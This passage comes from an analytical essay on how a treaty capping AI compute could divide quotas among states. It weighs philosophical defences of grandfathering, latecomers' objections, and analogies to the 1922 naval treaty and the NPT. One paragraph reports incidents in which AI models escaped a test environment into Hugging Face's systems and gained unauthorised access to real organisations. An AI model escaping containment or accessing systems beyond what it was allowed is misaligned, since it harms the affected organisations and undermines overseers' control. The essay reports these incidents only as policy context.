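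Several philosophers have since defended limited versions of grandfathering. Luc Bovens argues from past use, Carl Knight from the burden of cutting back, and Rudolf Schuessler from bad luck. A further argument, about bargaining, is that a treaty is useless without the largest users. These philosophers wrote about emissions, not AI, so the applications to compute that follow are new, and none of the philosophers has endorsed them.

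Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. In the strong version, past use alone determines a quota. In the moderate version, past use always counts in favour of a larger quota, but other considerations can outweigh it. In the weak version, it only breaks ties. None of the three philosophers defends the strong version, although a treaty that set every quota at the same percentage of present holdings would apply it.

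### Past use

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke held that people can come to own common land by working it. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, extends this to the atmosphere:

1. People who put an unowned resource to productive use gain a claim to go on using that much of it, provided they waste none and leave enough and as good for others.
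2. The early emissions of industrial countries met these conditions, because the atmosphere could absorb them harmlessly.
3. Once further use would harm others, nobody may expand, but existing users keep their claims.
4. Countries that emitted more before that point therefore have a claim to emit more now.

Nobody can fence off a piece of the atmosphere, so Bovens expresses the claims as quotas, like fishing quotas on a shared lake. Emissions after the safe limit was passed create no claim, even if nobody knew about the limit at the time. Bovens does not know when the limit was passed, but thinks today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then.

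Critics mostly attack the first premise. Knight objects that a right to claim unowned things is attractive only while everyone has it, but people born later find nothing left to claim. Bovens accepts part of this. If a town stops licensing boats when its lake is full, newcomers can find another lake or another hobby, but a country without emission rights cannot industrialise and has no such alternative. Fixing American and Indian emissions per person at an old ratio of, say, 100 to 1 would be "bordering on moral madness". Bovens therefore wants quotas that start unequal and converge, with rich countries also paying for the excess emissions they made after the limit.

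For compute, the common resource would have to be the amount of AI computing that the world can tolerate before the danger becomes too great, because companies make and sell the chips themselves. Exceeding that amount would harm everyone, including people who own no chips. Bovens's argument covers this kind of harm. He gives the example of farms that spoil the countryside for a nearby city, and argues that the city may stop new farms without breaking up the old ones.

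The second premise has an odd consequence for compute. If governments set the cap at the level they consider safe, the baseline date should be the day world compute passed that level, since later purchases earn no claim:

| Cap (million H100-equivalents) | World compute reached it |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | End of 2023 |
| 6.7 | End of 2024 |
| 10 | May 2025 |
| 20 | End of 2025 |
| 53 | End of 2026 |

A stricter cap thus implies an earlier baseline, which would give China a larger share. With a cap of 10 million chips, more than 80% of today's compute would give its owners no claim. Better algorithms would move the baseline later. If they make each chip three times as capable every year, a cap of 10 million chosen now is equivalent to 30 million a year ago, when the world had only 20 million, so the baseline would fall in 2026 instead of 2025.

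American export controls are a more serious problem for the argument. Locke's farmers fenced their own plots without stopping their neighbours from fencing others. Even if security concerns justify the controls, the United States did not gain its resulting share by leaving enough and as good for others.

One objection to Bovens is weaker for compute. Schuessler, in a passage that Kamminga quotes, compares the atmosphere to a cake: someone who has eaten quickly has no right to a larger piece of what remains. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so past emissions do use up future room. A chip that ran in 2024 takes up none of the computing allowed in 2027. (The models it trained may still exist, so some of the risk does accumulate.)

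Another defence, which Kamminga offers, is that oil was of little use until Western engineers built drills and engines, so the societies that turned it into a resource have a special claim to use it. If this argument worked for compute, it would favour whoever designed and manufactured the chips. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips but holds few of them, while many large holders bought theirs. Buyers have also already paid the inventors through the price of each chip, and inventing a chip does not increase the amount of compute that can be used safely.

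### The cost of cutting back

Knight's own argument does not treat past use as valuable in itself. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues from what people would lose:

1. A fair division takes account of how much each participant's welfare would fall.
2. Heavier users have arranged more of their lives around the resource, so bringing them down to a given level costs them more.
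3. Heavy past use is therefore one reason for a larger quota, which other reasons can outweigh.

Suppose two equally rich countries, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes, and must cut their combined emissions to 10. Equal quotas would take 5 tonnes from High and nothing from Low. Knight suggests something like 6 and 4, so High still makes most of the cut but adjusts less painfully. The ratio between them narrows from 2:1 to 1.5:1. In another of Knight's examples, Australia and Germany go from about 18 and 9 tonnes per person to 8 and 4, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged. The principle does not determine how far the ratio should narrow.

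Under the second premise, heavy users lose more in total because they have to cut more, not because each tonne is worth more to them. Knight thinks each tonne is probably worth less to them, because they have more waste that is easy to eliminate. A harder objection is that people may have chosen their dependence. Knight discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste and then asks for extra money to satisfy it. Knight replies that most heavy emitters never made such a choice, since they grew up in places where getting to work requires a car.

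Companies have a weaker excuse, because they decide how many chips to order. The dependence is also very recent. When compute grows 2.5 times a year, a 60% cut returns a holder to what it had a year earlier. Some customers would lose services they had begun to rely on, but few people depend on the compute added in the past year as much as Australians depend on cars.

Short chip lifetimes also make the claim temporary. Suppose chips last four years and a country whose compute has been growing at that rate stops buying them. It loses about 4% of its compute in the first year, 14% by the end of the second, 38% by the end of the third, and the rest in the fourth. It could therefore halve its compute in a little over three years without scrapping any working chips. Making the same cut within a year would be much more expensive, because hardly any chips would be ready to retire. Knight's argument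 therefore supports a transition of about one chip lifetime, but gives little support to a larger quota after that.

Contracts can make the dependence last longer. An AI developer that has leased a data centre for 15 years might still owe 11 years of rent when its first chips wear out. That loss is real, but it doesn't show that the developer needs a quota of its own, because money can repay it and the developer might sublet the building to someone with a quota. If the developer signed the lease after treaty talks began, it is also in much the same position as Louis.

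A sudden cut would disrupt developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while the cloud companies would lose rental income. Knight's reasoning therefore supports counting compute by user, at least where owners could easily find other customers. A treaty that counted by owner would give the quota to Microsoft or Amazon, which could then rent it to someone else.

The argument gives very little support for larger quotas for rich countries than for poor ones. Knight gives priority to the emissions poor countries need to develop, and applies grandfathering mainly among countries of similar wealth. The same approach to compute might justify a somewhat larger quota for the United States than for Germany, but not one seven times the size of China's, let alone a similar advantage over India.

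### Bad luck and broken expectations

Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, asks for less than Knight does:

1. People who suffer a serious shock through no fault of their own deserve time to adapt.
2. Around 1990, people in industrial countries learned that the fuels they already depended on were changing the climate, which was a shock of this kind.
3. They may therefore reduce emissions step by step from their 1990 level, instead of moving at once to equal shares.

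Schuessler would give the people concerned extra time to adapt but not compensation, since they are fairly rich. As they adapt, they need less extra time, and their larger quotas should shrink accordingly.

Whether the second premise holds for compute depends on the order of events. People came to depend on fossil fuels before they were warned about them. The first draft treaties to cap compute, however, appeared in 2023, when the world had at most 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and about 97% of the present total came later. Companies that bought chips in 2025 or 2026 may have thought a cap unlikely, but they could hardly have been unaware that caps had been proposed.

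A proposal from researchers is admittedly a weak warning. Companies plan around what governments do, and this is the basis of a related argument about *legitimate expectations*, which are expectations that someone else has a duty to honour or to pay for. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* applies it to oil and coal companies:

1. Anyone who foreseeably causes others to form a false expectation, and to spend money because of it, owes them compensation.
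2. Governments led fossil fuel companies to expect that they could keep producing, by granting exploration licences and paying subsidies.
3. If governments now stop production, they owe the companies the money spent in reliance on that expectation.

The argument's weak point is whether the expectation was reasonable. Axel Gosseries, whose work Knight discusses, argues that after 1995, when the UN's climate panel published its second report, high emitters should have seen that the old rules were illegitimate. Knight answers that ordinary people could not easily see this, because the harm was remote and prominent figures were denying it. This defence is little use to a company with billions to spend on data centres. According to the chapter from E-International Relations, reasonableness depends on the evidence an investor should have had, and large companies have greater means to find it.

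American companies could still make a fair case against their own government. It has never capped the country's total compute, and in May 2025 it abandoned even its caps on exports. A company that ordered chips that summer had good reason to expect no domestic limit. Years of warnings from outside government do not invalidate this claim, but clear official signals, such as the opening of treaty talks, would.

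Even a successful claim would not produce a larger quota. Suppose a company spent $3 billion on chips and expected to earn $10 billion from them. It could claim the $3 billion, minus the chips' resale value, but not the lost profit. Its government would owe the money. China and India did nothing to create the company's expectation, so they have no reason to accept smaller quotas because of it. Governments cannot make the claim for themselves, because no world regulator told them that compute would stay unlimited.

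Schuessler's argument is strongest for those who had no say in the build-out, such as a hospital that adopted an AI service because its supplier switched to one. Giving them time to adapt could mean letting existing chips run until they wear out, which would help the hospital even if its country did not get a permanently larger quota.

### Getting the leading powers to join

Negotiators are more likely to use an argument about participation:

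1. A cap on compute achieves little if the leading powers stay outside.
2. They will join only if they expect to do better with the treaty than without it.
3. They would not join if their quotas were no larger than other countries'.
4. Everyone is better off with an unequal treaty than with none.
5. Other countries should therefore accept larger quotas for the leading powers.

Knight calls this the realist justification and compares it to paying protection money. It may be right to pay, but that does not give the extortionist a right to the money. Bovens likewise compares it to making concessions to the Mafia to avoid bloodshed. These comparisons are harsh on a government that merely declines to sign a treaty, but they show that the reason for the larger quota is the government's power to refuse. Unlike an entitlement, that reason would disappear if the government lost that power or came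 to want the treaty for its own sake.

The third premise is the weakest, because nobody knows how large a quota the leading powers would insist on. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose the United States values every 10% of the world cap at 1 point. It expects 7 points from carrying on without a treaty, and it values the safety that a treaty would bring at 4 points. A 30% quota is then enough to make joining as good as staying out, even though the country now has 72% of the compute:

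smallest acceptable quota (in points) = value of no treaty − value of the treaty's safety

If the United States valued safety at 6 points, it would settle for 10%. A government therefore has an incentive to understate its fear of advanced AI. Other governments can only guess how much it really values safety, and may concede far more than they need to. Its present holdings are weak evidence of that value, so the argument gives no particular support to a historical baseline.

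The participation argument also helps countries that hold few chips, because what a state could do outside the treaty depends on what it can build in future. A latecomer might have 2% of world compute but enough money, electricity and chip supplies to reach 10% in three years. A historical baseline would give it 2%, but it could hold out for more, so the participation argument applies to it as much as to the United States. India and China had this kind of bargaining power over the ozone treaty, and joined only once there was a fund to help pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals.

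By the same logic, states gain from building up their ability to develop AI outside a treaty. A government that expects talks might subsidise a chip factory partly to strengthen its bargaining position. Treaty members could weaken a state's threat to stay out by refusing to sell chips and equipment to non-members, as the MIRI draft would normally require. Whoever controls Taiwan's chip exports could therefore have more leverage than many countries with large data centres.

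Members with larger quotas can also compensate the others with something besides quotas. In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) contrasts dividing emission permits in isolation with dividing them as part of a wider account of justice that includes poverty, trade and health. If negotiators treated compute in isolation, every extra chip allowed to the United States would be a loss for another member. In a wider deal, the United States could keep a larger quota and give latecomers money or access to AI models in return. Kokotajlo similarly defends the American advantage in Plan A because the United States would give up its lead in algorithms.

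### Owning chips and having a quota

Incumbents may also make a simpler argument, that they own the chips. Ownership gives them strong protections: nobody may take the chips without good cause and, normally, payment, and the owners may store them or sell them to any lawful buyer. But owning something rarely includes a right to use it however one likes. Buying a trawler, for example, does not give the buyer a fishing quota. A right to run chips under a cap is a right to part of the permitted risk, which the chip maker never owned and so could not sell.

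Suppose a state with no AI chips legally buys 100,000 H100-equivalents for about $3 billion, and they arrive the day before the baseline date. Another state, also with no chips, had placed an identical order but cancelled it to help the negotiations. If the treaty counts holdings and sets quotas at half the baseline, the buyer receives a quota of 50,000 and the other state receives nothing.

None of the moral arguments for grandfathering supports that difference. The buyer has not put any of the common resource to productive use, as Bovens requires. Knight's reason doesn't apply, because nobody depends on chips that are still in crates, and the buyer knew about the talks, so the cap did not surprise it. Under the participation argument, the buyer has a little leverage because it could run the chips outside the treaty, but they would wear out in about four years and it might struggle to replace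 them. The neighbour, which has $3 billion to spend, has much the same leverage.

Caney's distinction between two kinds of rights-holder supports the same conclusion. Caney calls a holder *fundamental* if the right protects its own interests, and *derivative* if it holds the right to protect someone else. If states hold compute quotas on behalf of their people, the size of a quota should depend on what those people need, which a delivery of hardware does not change overnight.

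The case would be different if the buyer had installed the chips three years earlier and its hospitals and tax office now ran on them. Knight would then see a reason for a larger quota, at least until those services could move elsewhere. A count of chips on a single day would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a treaty would have to require records of how long each chip had been running and what it was used for.

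The buyer still owns its 100,000 chips even if it gets no quota. It could sell them to a state with room under its cap, though probably at a loss, since a cap would reduce demand. It might ask for help with that loss, but it knew the risk when it bought during the talks. A quota would be worth far more to it than a refund, because under a holder-based rule the quota would outlast the chips.

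## Objections latecomers would raise

States with few AI chips could object to grandfathered quotas on four grounds. The quotas would reward the countries that created the danger. They would limit everyone else's development. They would keep latecomers weaker than their rivals for as long as the treaty lasted. And the United States would benefit from a baseline that its own export controls had shaped.

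Latecomers differ too much to press all four objections with equal force. China has the second-largest stock of chips and an industry that produces them. The Gulf states and Europe have money, India has a very large population, and many poor states have neither much money nor many people.

### What governments have said

In 2025 and 2026, governments often complained about unequal access to AI, but most were asking for more compute, not objecting to a limit on it.

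The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China at the UN, has come closest to objecting. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in New York on 8 May, the G77 warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide, and asked for rules that "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". A compute cap would be such a constraint, although the group was more likely thinking of export controls. In most of the statement, it asks for computing resources, finance and technology transfer.

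*Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) describes the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July. There the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Its second *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) proposed voluntary funding, training and help for universities and regulators. A government could support all of this general call for access while also supporting a cap.

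In India's statement to the UN's new panel of AI scientists, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Parvathaneni (2026) asked the panel not to focus only on risks. In September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that every country should be free to create its own models, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). That freedom could conflict with a quota too small to train a competitive model. But Jaishankar did not say how powerful the models should be, and many useful ones would fit within even a strict quota.

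Chinese officials have talked more about power. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, opposed putting one country's security above that of others and warned of "new historical injustice in AI". The foreign ministry's AI coordinator, Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, said that a few countries or companies should not monopolise AI resources. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, placed Xi's remarks in the context of American restrictions on technology sales. Xi did not discuss a limit that would bind both China and the United States.

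China's sharpest reaction came in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for AI companies to slow down and urging Washington to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. Beijing rejected it within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the response to the commerce ministry, while *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) attributes it to the foreign ministry. Because Amodei had combined a slowdown with export controls, the response is poor evidence of how China would treat a cap that also applied to American compute.

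Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, has opposed limits more directly. He told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that worries about AI should not lead to restrictions on it. His remarks, reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), are his own and not official policy.

The G77, Xi, Sun and India's ambassador did not mention a cap on total compute or a baseline year. The objections below are therefore ones latecomers could raise, based on their stated concerns and interests. A government might drop some of them if the treaty offered enough in return.

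### Rewarding those who created the danger

1. Governments would need a cap because of the most powerful AI systems.
2. A few companies, most of them American, built those systems.
3. Grandfathering would give the largest quotas to those companies or their home country.
4. Nobody should profit from a danger they helped to create.

Quota holders would profit because a cap would make compute scarce and raise its price. Suppose a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents raises what each one earns by $2,000 a year. American holders, with 72% of the quota, would earn an extra $14.4 billion a year, and Chinese holders, with 10%, would earn an extra $2 billion. Customers everywhere would pay the higher prices, including those in countries with almost no quota.

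Incumbents could reply that a cap at half of present compute would also take away half of their chips, about 7.2 million H100-equivalents for the United States and about one million for China. That is hardly a reward compared with having no treaty, but grandfathering would still favor incumbents relative to other ways of dividing the same cap, so this reply does not fully answer the objection.

A better reply is that chip holdings are a poor measure of who caused the danger. The five leading developers use less than a third of the world's AI compute. An Indian opinion article by Mithun MK (2026), *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, cites two of the year's incidents. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had gained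 unauthorised access to real organisations. Both companies rent nearly all their chips, so a penalty based on chip ownership would fall on Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

China would also have trouble using this objection, because most of the world sees it as an incumbent. Mithun MK warns against a pause that preserves the lead of both American and Chinese companies. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports a joint statement in which two civil society coalitions likewise blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations".

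The objection supports taking some of the scarcity profit from incumbents, for example through an annual fee on large quotas that pays for inspections and for computing in poorer countries. It is much less useful for deciding how many chips each country should have.

### Limits on development

1. Countries increasingly need computing power for health care, education, farming and industry.
2. Latecomers have little of it now, so they need to grow faster than incumbents.
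3. A grandfathered cap would prevent that.
4. It would therefore limit their development, even though their present use poses little danger.

Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, told a UN forum in June 2025 that Brazil had 0.2% of the world's computing power, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). If that share also holds for AI chips, Brazil had about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or one for every 5,300 people. The United States had one for every 24. A cap based on those holdings would keep the per-person ratio between the two countries at more than 200 to 1.

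One reply is that development depends on using AI, which does not require local chips. A hospital in Brazil can use a model that runs in Texas. Steibel similarly said that the aim was access and that Brazil did not necessarily need its own capacity. He suggested an alliance to buy computing power jointly for its members, as Gavi does with vaccines. Better algorithms would help too. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then two years from now Brazil's 40,000 H100-equivalents could train a model that would take 360,000 to train in the same time today.

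A country that relies on foreign chips can lose access to them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between "dependency and weakness". A state that adopts American or Chinese AI gives the supplier the power to cut off service, copy sensitive data or hold back the best models, while one that avoids foreign AI falls behind economically and militarily. India has already worried about being cut off. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that, in June 2026, New Delhi said Washington had promised continued access to AI after restrictions involving Anthropic. A later American government could withdraw such a promise more easily than a treaty obligation.

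Full independence is not a realistic alternative for most states either. Joshi (2026) draws this conclusion from India and the United Arab Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, but thinks countries can still avoid depending on either superpower.

How far a cap would limit development depends on what it covers. A limit on the largest training runs would have little effect on most latecomers for now. According to analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), India is not at the frontier and is more immediately concerned with adopting AI widely. A low cap on all AI chips would be far more harmful, because hospitals and schools would compete with AI developers for the same quota. Incumbents could answer much of the objection by guaranteeing access or by exempting small national stocks of chips, but neither would give latecomers much control.

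### A frozen ranking

1. AI contributes to military and economic power.
2. A state with more compute can run more AI systems and develop better ones.
3. A grandfathered cap would keep the United States about seven times ahead of China for as long as the treaty lasted.
4. No major power should agree to remain that far behind a rival.

Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment, while a deal that let China catch up would probably fail in Washington. Chinese commentary supports the first claim. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the state-owned Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both the Americans who want a slowdown and those who do not as trying to contain China. On the American side, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that other nations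 would use any limit on American AI companies to catch up or overtake them.

The best reply is that China might fall further behind without a treaty. Its share of known AI clusters more than halved between the end of 2021 and mid-2025, and the American share of world compute is still rising. A fixed ratio of seven to one would be better for China than a ratio that rose to ten to one. This reply works only while China expects its position to get worse. If its chip factories improved quickly, the fixed ratio would start to hold it back.

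### The 5:5:3 naval ratio

The great powers once signed a treaty with a fixed ratio of this kind. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three largest navies stop building battleships and scrap 66 of them, counting those under construction or planned. Hughes used existing fleets as the measure of what each country could keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set these limits on battleships and battlecruisers:

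| State | Limit (tons) | Relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The limits for the first three states give the ratio its usual name, 5:5:3. Japan wanted 70%, partly because of how its naval planners expected a war to go. They thought that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending one:

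American advantage = 1 ÷ Japan's ratio

By this reckoning, the American fleet would be too weak at 70%, when it would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, but strong enough at 60%, when it would be 1.67 times as strong. The difference was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed, but Japanese planners believed it could decide a war.

The delegations also disagreed about how to count unfinished ships. The Americans counted them in proportion to the work completed. The Japanese argued that a ship counted only once it could fight, which gave Japan a higher ratio. Negotiators of AI compute quotas would have the same dispute about chips that don't yet have power.

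Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. It also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for 60%, so Hughes could safely refuse more. The United States gave up the most ships, 30 of the 66 in the original proposal.

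A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but many of its naval officers still considered the terms humiliating. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every navy. The United States and Britain refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. The limits lapsed two years later.

The R Street Institute overlooks how much the treaty had protected Japan when it concludes that the treaty favoured the party willing to leave it. Japan did build larger battleships after leaving, but American industry was several times larger than Japan's, and in an unrestricted race Japan might well have ended up below 60%. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio largely for that reason.

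The ratio was also only one cause of the withdrawal. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and officers who opposed the naval limits had gained control of the navy. A government set on expansion would probably have withdrawn even with a ratio of 70%.

The case supports part of the security objection. A rising power may accept a lower limit when it fears a race and gets something else for its security, but it can become harder to satisfy as its prospects or politics change. This would happen much sooner under a compute treaty, because AI capacity grows far faster than any navy did.

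Leaving a compute treaty would be harder, however, because a state that left might be unable to buy chips, whereas Japan had its own shipyards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 for the nuclear goods that exporting states control. China is a partial exception because it makes some of its own chips.

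### A baseline shaped by export controls

China has a further objection that no other latecomer can press as strongly:

1. A country should not get a larger quota by stopping a rival from buying chips.
2. American export controls have reduced China's holdings since October 2022.
3. The supply of advanced chips is limited, so some of the chips that China could not buy went to American companies instead.
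4. A recent baseline would therefore give the United States a quota it gained partly through its own controls.

The second premise is hard to deny. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls from October 2022 to April 2025, when Washington blocked even the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. The size of the effect is much less clear. There are several ways to estimate what China would have had at the end of 2025, when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents:

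| Basis for China's baseline | Share of world total | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | 7% | 1.4 |
| China's estimated share at the end of 2023 | 13% | 2.6 |
| China's spending relative to American spending | about 20% | 4.1 |
| China's share of known clusters in December 2021 | 38% | 7.6 |

The third row uses a comparison by Abecassis and colleagues, who expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion. Together the two countries had about 16.4 million H100-equivalents, and splitting them three to one would give China 4.1 million. The estimate is rough because the controls also affected spending. Some Chinese companies may have spent less because they could not get the best chips, while others spent more on domestic replacements.

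Applications to buy chips would not be a better guide. In 2026 they far exceeded both licences and deliveries, but Beijing's own import restrictions account for part of the gap. If the treaty counted applications, every company would also have a reason to apply for more chips than it wanted.

An American negotiator would reply that the controls were a security measure. According to The News International, Amodei's essay argued that Americans and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI. For anyone who agrees, China's low share is the intended result of the controls, and a corrected baseline would undo it. That may explain why the United States would refuse a correction, but it gives China no reason to accept an uncorrected baseline that rests on the American view that China is dangerous.

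China therefore has a fair claim to some correction. The correction can't be exact, because nobody can observe how many chips China would otherwise have bought. The parties could instead choose an earlier baseline year or negotiate a fixed supplement, as the HFC amendment to the ozone treaty did when it added a percentage of each country's baseline for an older gas to its HFC baseline.

A larger quota would also be useless to China without the chips to fill it. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. To fill a quota of 4.1 million, it would have to make about 2.1 million more or persuade the United States to sell them. Relaxing the export controls may matter more to China than correcting the baseline.

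### The baseline each latecomer would prefer

Governments have not said which baseline they want, but their holdings and plans suggest quite different answers:

| Latecomer | Likely preference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | A year before October 2022 | Its share was highest before the export controls |
| Europe | The end of 2022 | Its share of known clusters peaked then |
| Gulf states | A future year, counted by host country | They are building now, often with foreign companies |
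| India | Population, or a much later year | Its population share far exceeds its share of chips |
| Poor states | A minimum quota they can rent out | They have few chips in any year |

China and the European Union could both gain from an old baseline, but they would choose different years. The EU's share of known clusters peaked at the end of 2022, by which time China's share had already fallen by a quarter from its 2020 level.

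A later baseline date would help Europe less than its plans suggest. Abecassis and colleagues list five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all 500,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would have the computing power of 1.25 million H100s, less than 1% of the expected world total at the end of 2027.

The Gulf states would care even more about whether a chip is credited to the country that hosts it or to its owner's country. Suppose one of them has a 100-megawatt site at the end of 2026 and a one-gigawatt site two years later. With B200s, its compute would grow from 120,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. World compute would also grow more than sixfold, so the state's share would rise only from 0.23% to 0.35%. If American companies owned 80% of the chips, crediting them to the owner's country would cut that share to 0.07%. *U.S. AI Statecraft*,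 from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats the Saudi and Emirati projects as part of an American strategy, so heavy American ownership is a real possibility.

Aletihad (2026) reported in February that India expects more than $200 billion of investment over two years as it tries to catch up. If half of that bought chips at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, India would add 3.3 million H100-equivalents, about 2.4% of the expected world total at the end of 2027. India has about 18% of the world's people, and no likely count of its chips would give it a quota anywhere near that share, so it would do better to argue for a quota per person. Failing that, it could ask for a long delay, as it did over HFCs.

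A quota per person would not be enough for a poor state. A poor country of 30 million people would get about 73,000 H100-equivalents under a world cap of 20 million, but buying them would cost about $2.2 billion. The country would benefit only if it could rent out the quota or exchange it for access to AI.

These differences would weaken the latecomers as a group. The United States could win over Gulf governments with a host-country rule, or Europe with a 2022 baseline, without offering India anything. China could offer poor states a minimum quota while giving up little itself.

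### The cut-off date in the nuclear treaty

An unequal treaty can still attract almost every country. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other member had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no other state could still qualify by testing a bomb.

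India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it discriminatory. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested one in October 1964, but India did not test one until 1974 and would have had to join as a non-nuclear state. Even so, about 190 states joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

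The NPT has survived despite its unequal baseline, so such a baseline does not always make a treaty illegitimate in the eyes of latecomers. Members had other reasons to accept it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the central exchange, in which the nuclear states kept their weapons and the others got access to nuclear power in compensation. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many members did not want a bomb and mainly wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one. Others relied on an ally's weapons for protection, and some joined under pressure.

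India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep the option of a bomb, and all three built one. India eventually escaped much of the penalty for staying out when the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to trade with it in civilian nuclear technology. A large latecomer to a compute treaty might likewise expect to stay out and negotiate better terms later.

Compute quotas would probably meet more resistance than the NPT did, because nearly all governments want AI, while most never wanted nuclear weapons. A country can also run nuclear power stations without building a bomb, but as Scher points out, the same AI capability is both useful and dangerous. The NPT is a closer model for banning the most dangerous training runs in return for access to other AI than for limiting every country's chips.

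A compute treaty could also do without a cut-off date. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of powerful AI. A latecomer could qualify in any year by meeting the standard, whereas India had no way to become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT after 1966. Poor states would need help to set up a regulator, and the agency would have to apply the same standard to the United States.

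### More states at the frontier

Incumbents can reply to all four objections that if AI is dangerous enough to need a cap, spreading the ability to build the most powerful systems could make the danger worse. Scher argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that the spread of powerful AI, even to friendly states, could lead to theft, misuse by authoritarian governments and leaks to hostile militaries.

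If each state at the frontier has the same independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one among *n* states is:

chance of a disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2%, the chance is 4% for two states, 10% for five and 18% for ten. On these assumptions, a treaty that gave ten countries enough compute for a frontier programme would be much more dangerous than one that gave it to two.

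However, the assumptions favour the incumbents. The risk from each state may depend on how much compute it has, how carefully it works and whether it is racing a rival. Two states that distrust each other could be more dangerous than five that inspect one another's data centres. The Cairo Review argues that American efforts to exclude China have already blocked progress on international safety rules.

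Equal shares might also leave fewer states at the frontier. Suppose a frontier programme needs one million H100-equivalents and the world cap is 10 million. With 72% of the cap, the United States could run seven such programmes. If 190 states split the cap equally, each would have about 53,000, and none could run a programme alone. States could pool their quotas, though, and Abecassis and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement in which middle-sized powers build frontier models together. A treaty meant to keep the number of frontier programmes low would need to forbid such pooling or limit the size of training runs.

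The safety reply therefore supports limiting frontier programmes everywhere, including in the United States, but it does not show that the country with the most chips should keep them. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would give up the American lead in AI. If dangerous training were strictly limited, extra chips for Brazilian hospitals or Indian universities would add much less risk, and incumbents would have a weaker safety argument for refusing them.

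## Dividing a national quota among companies

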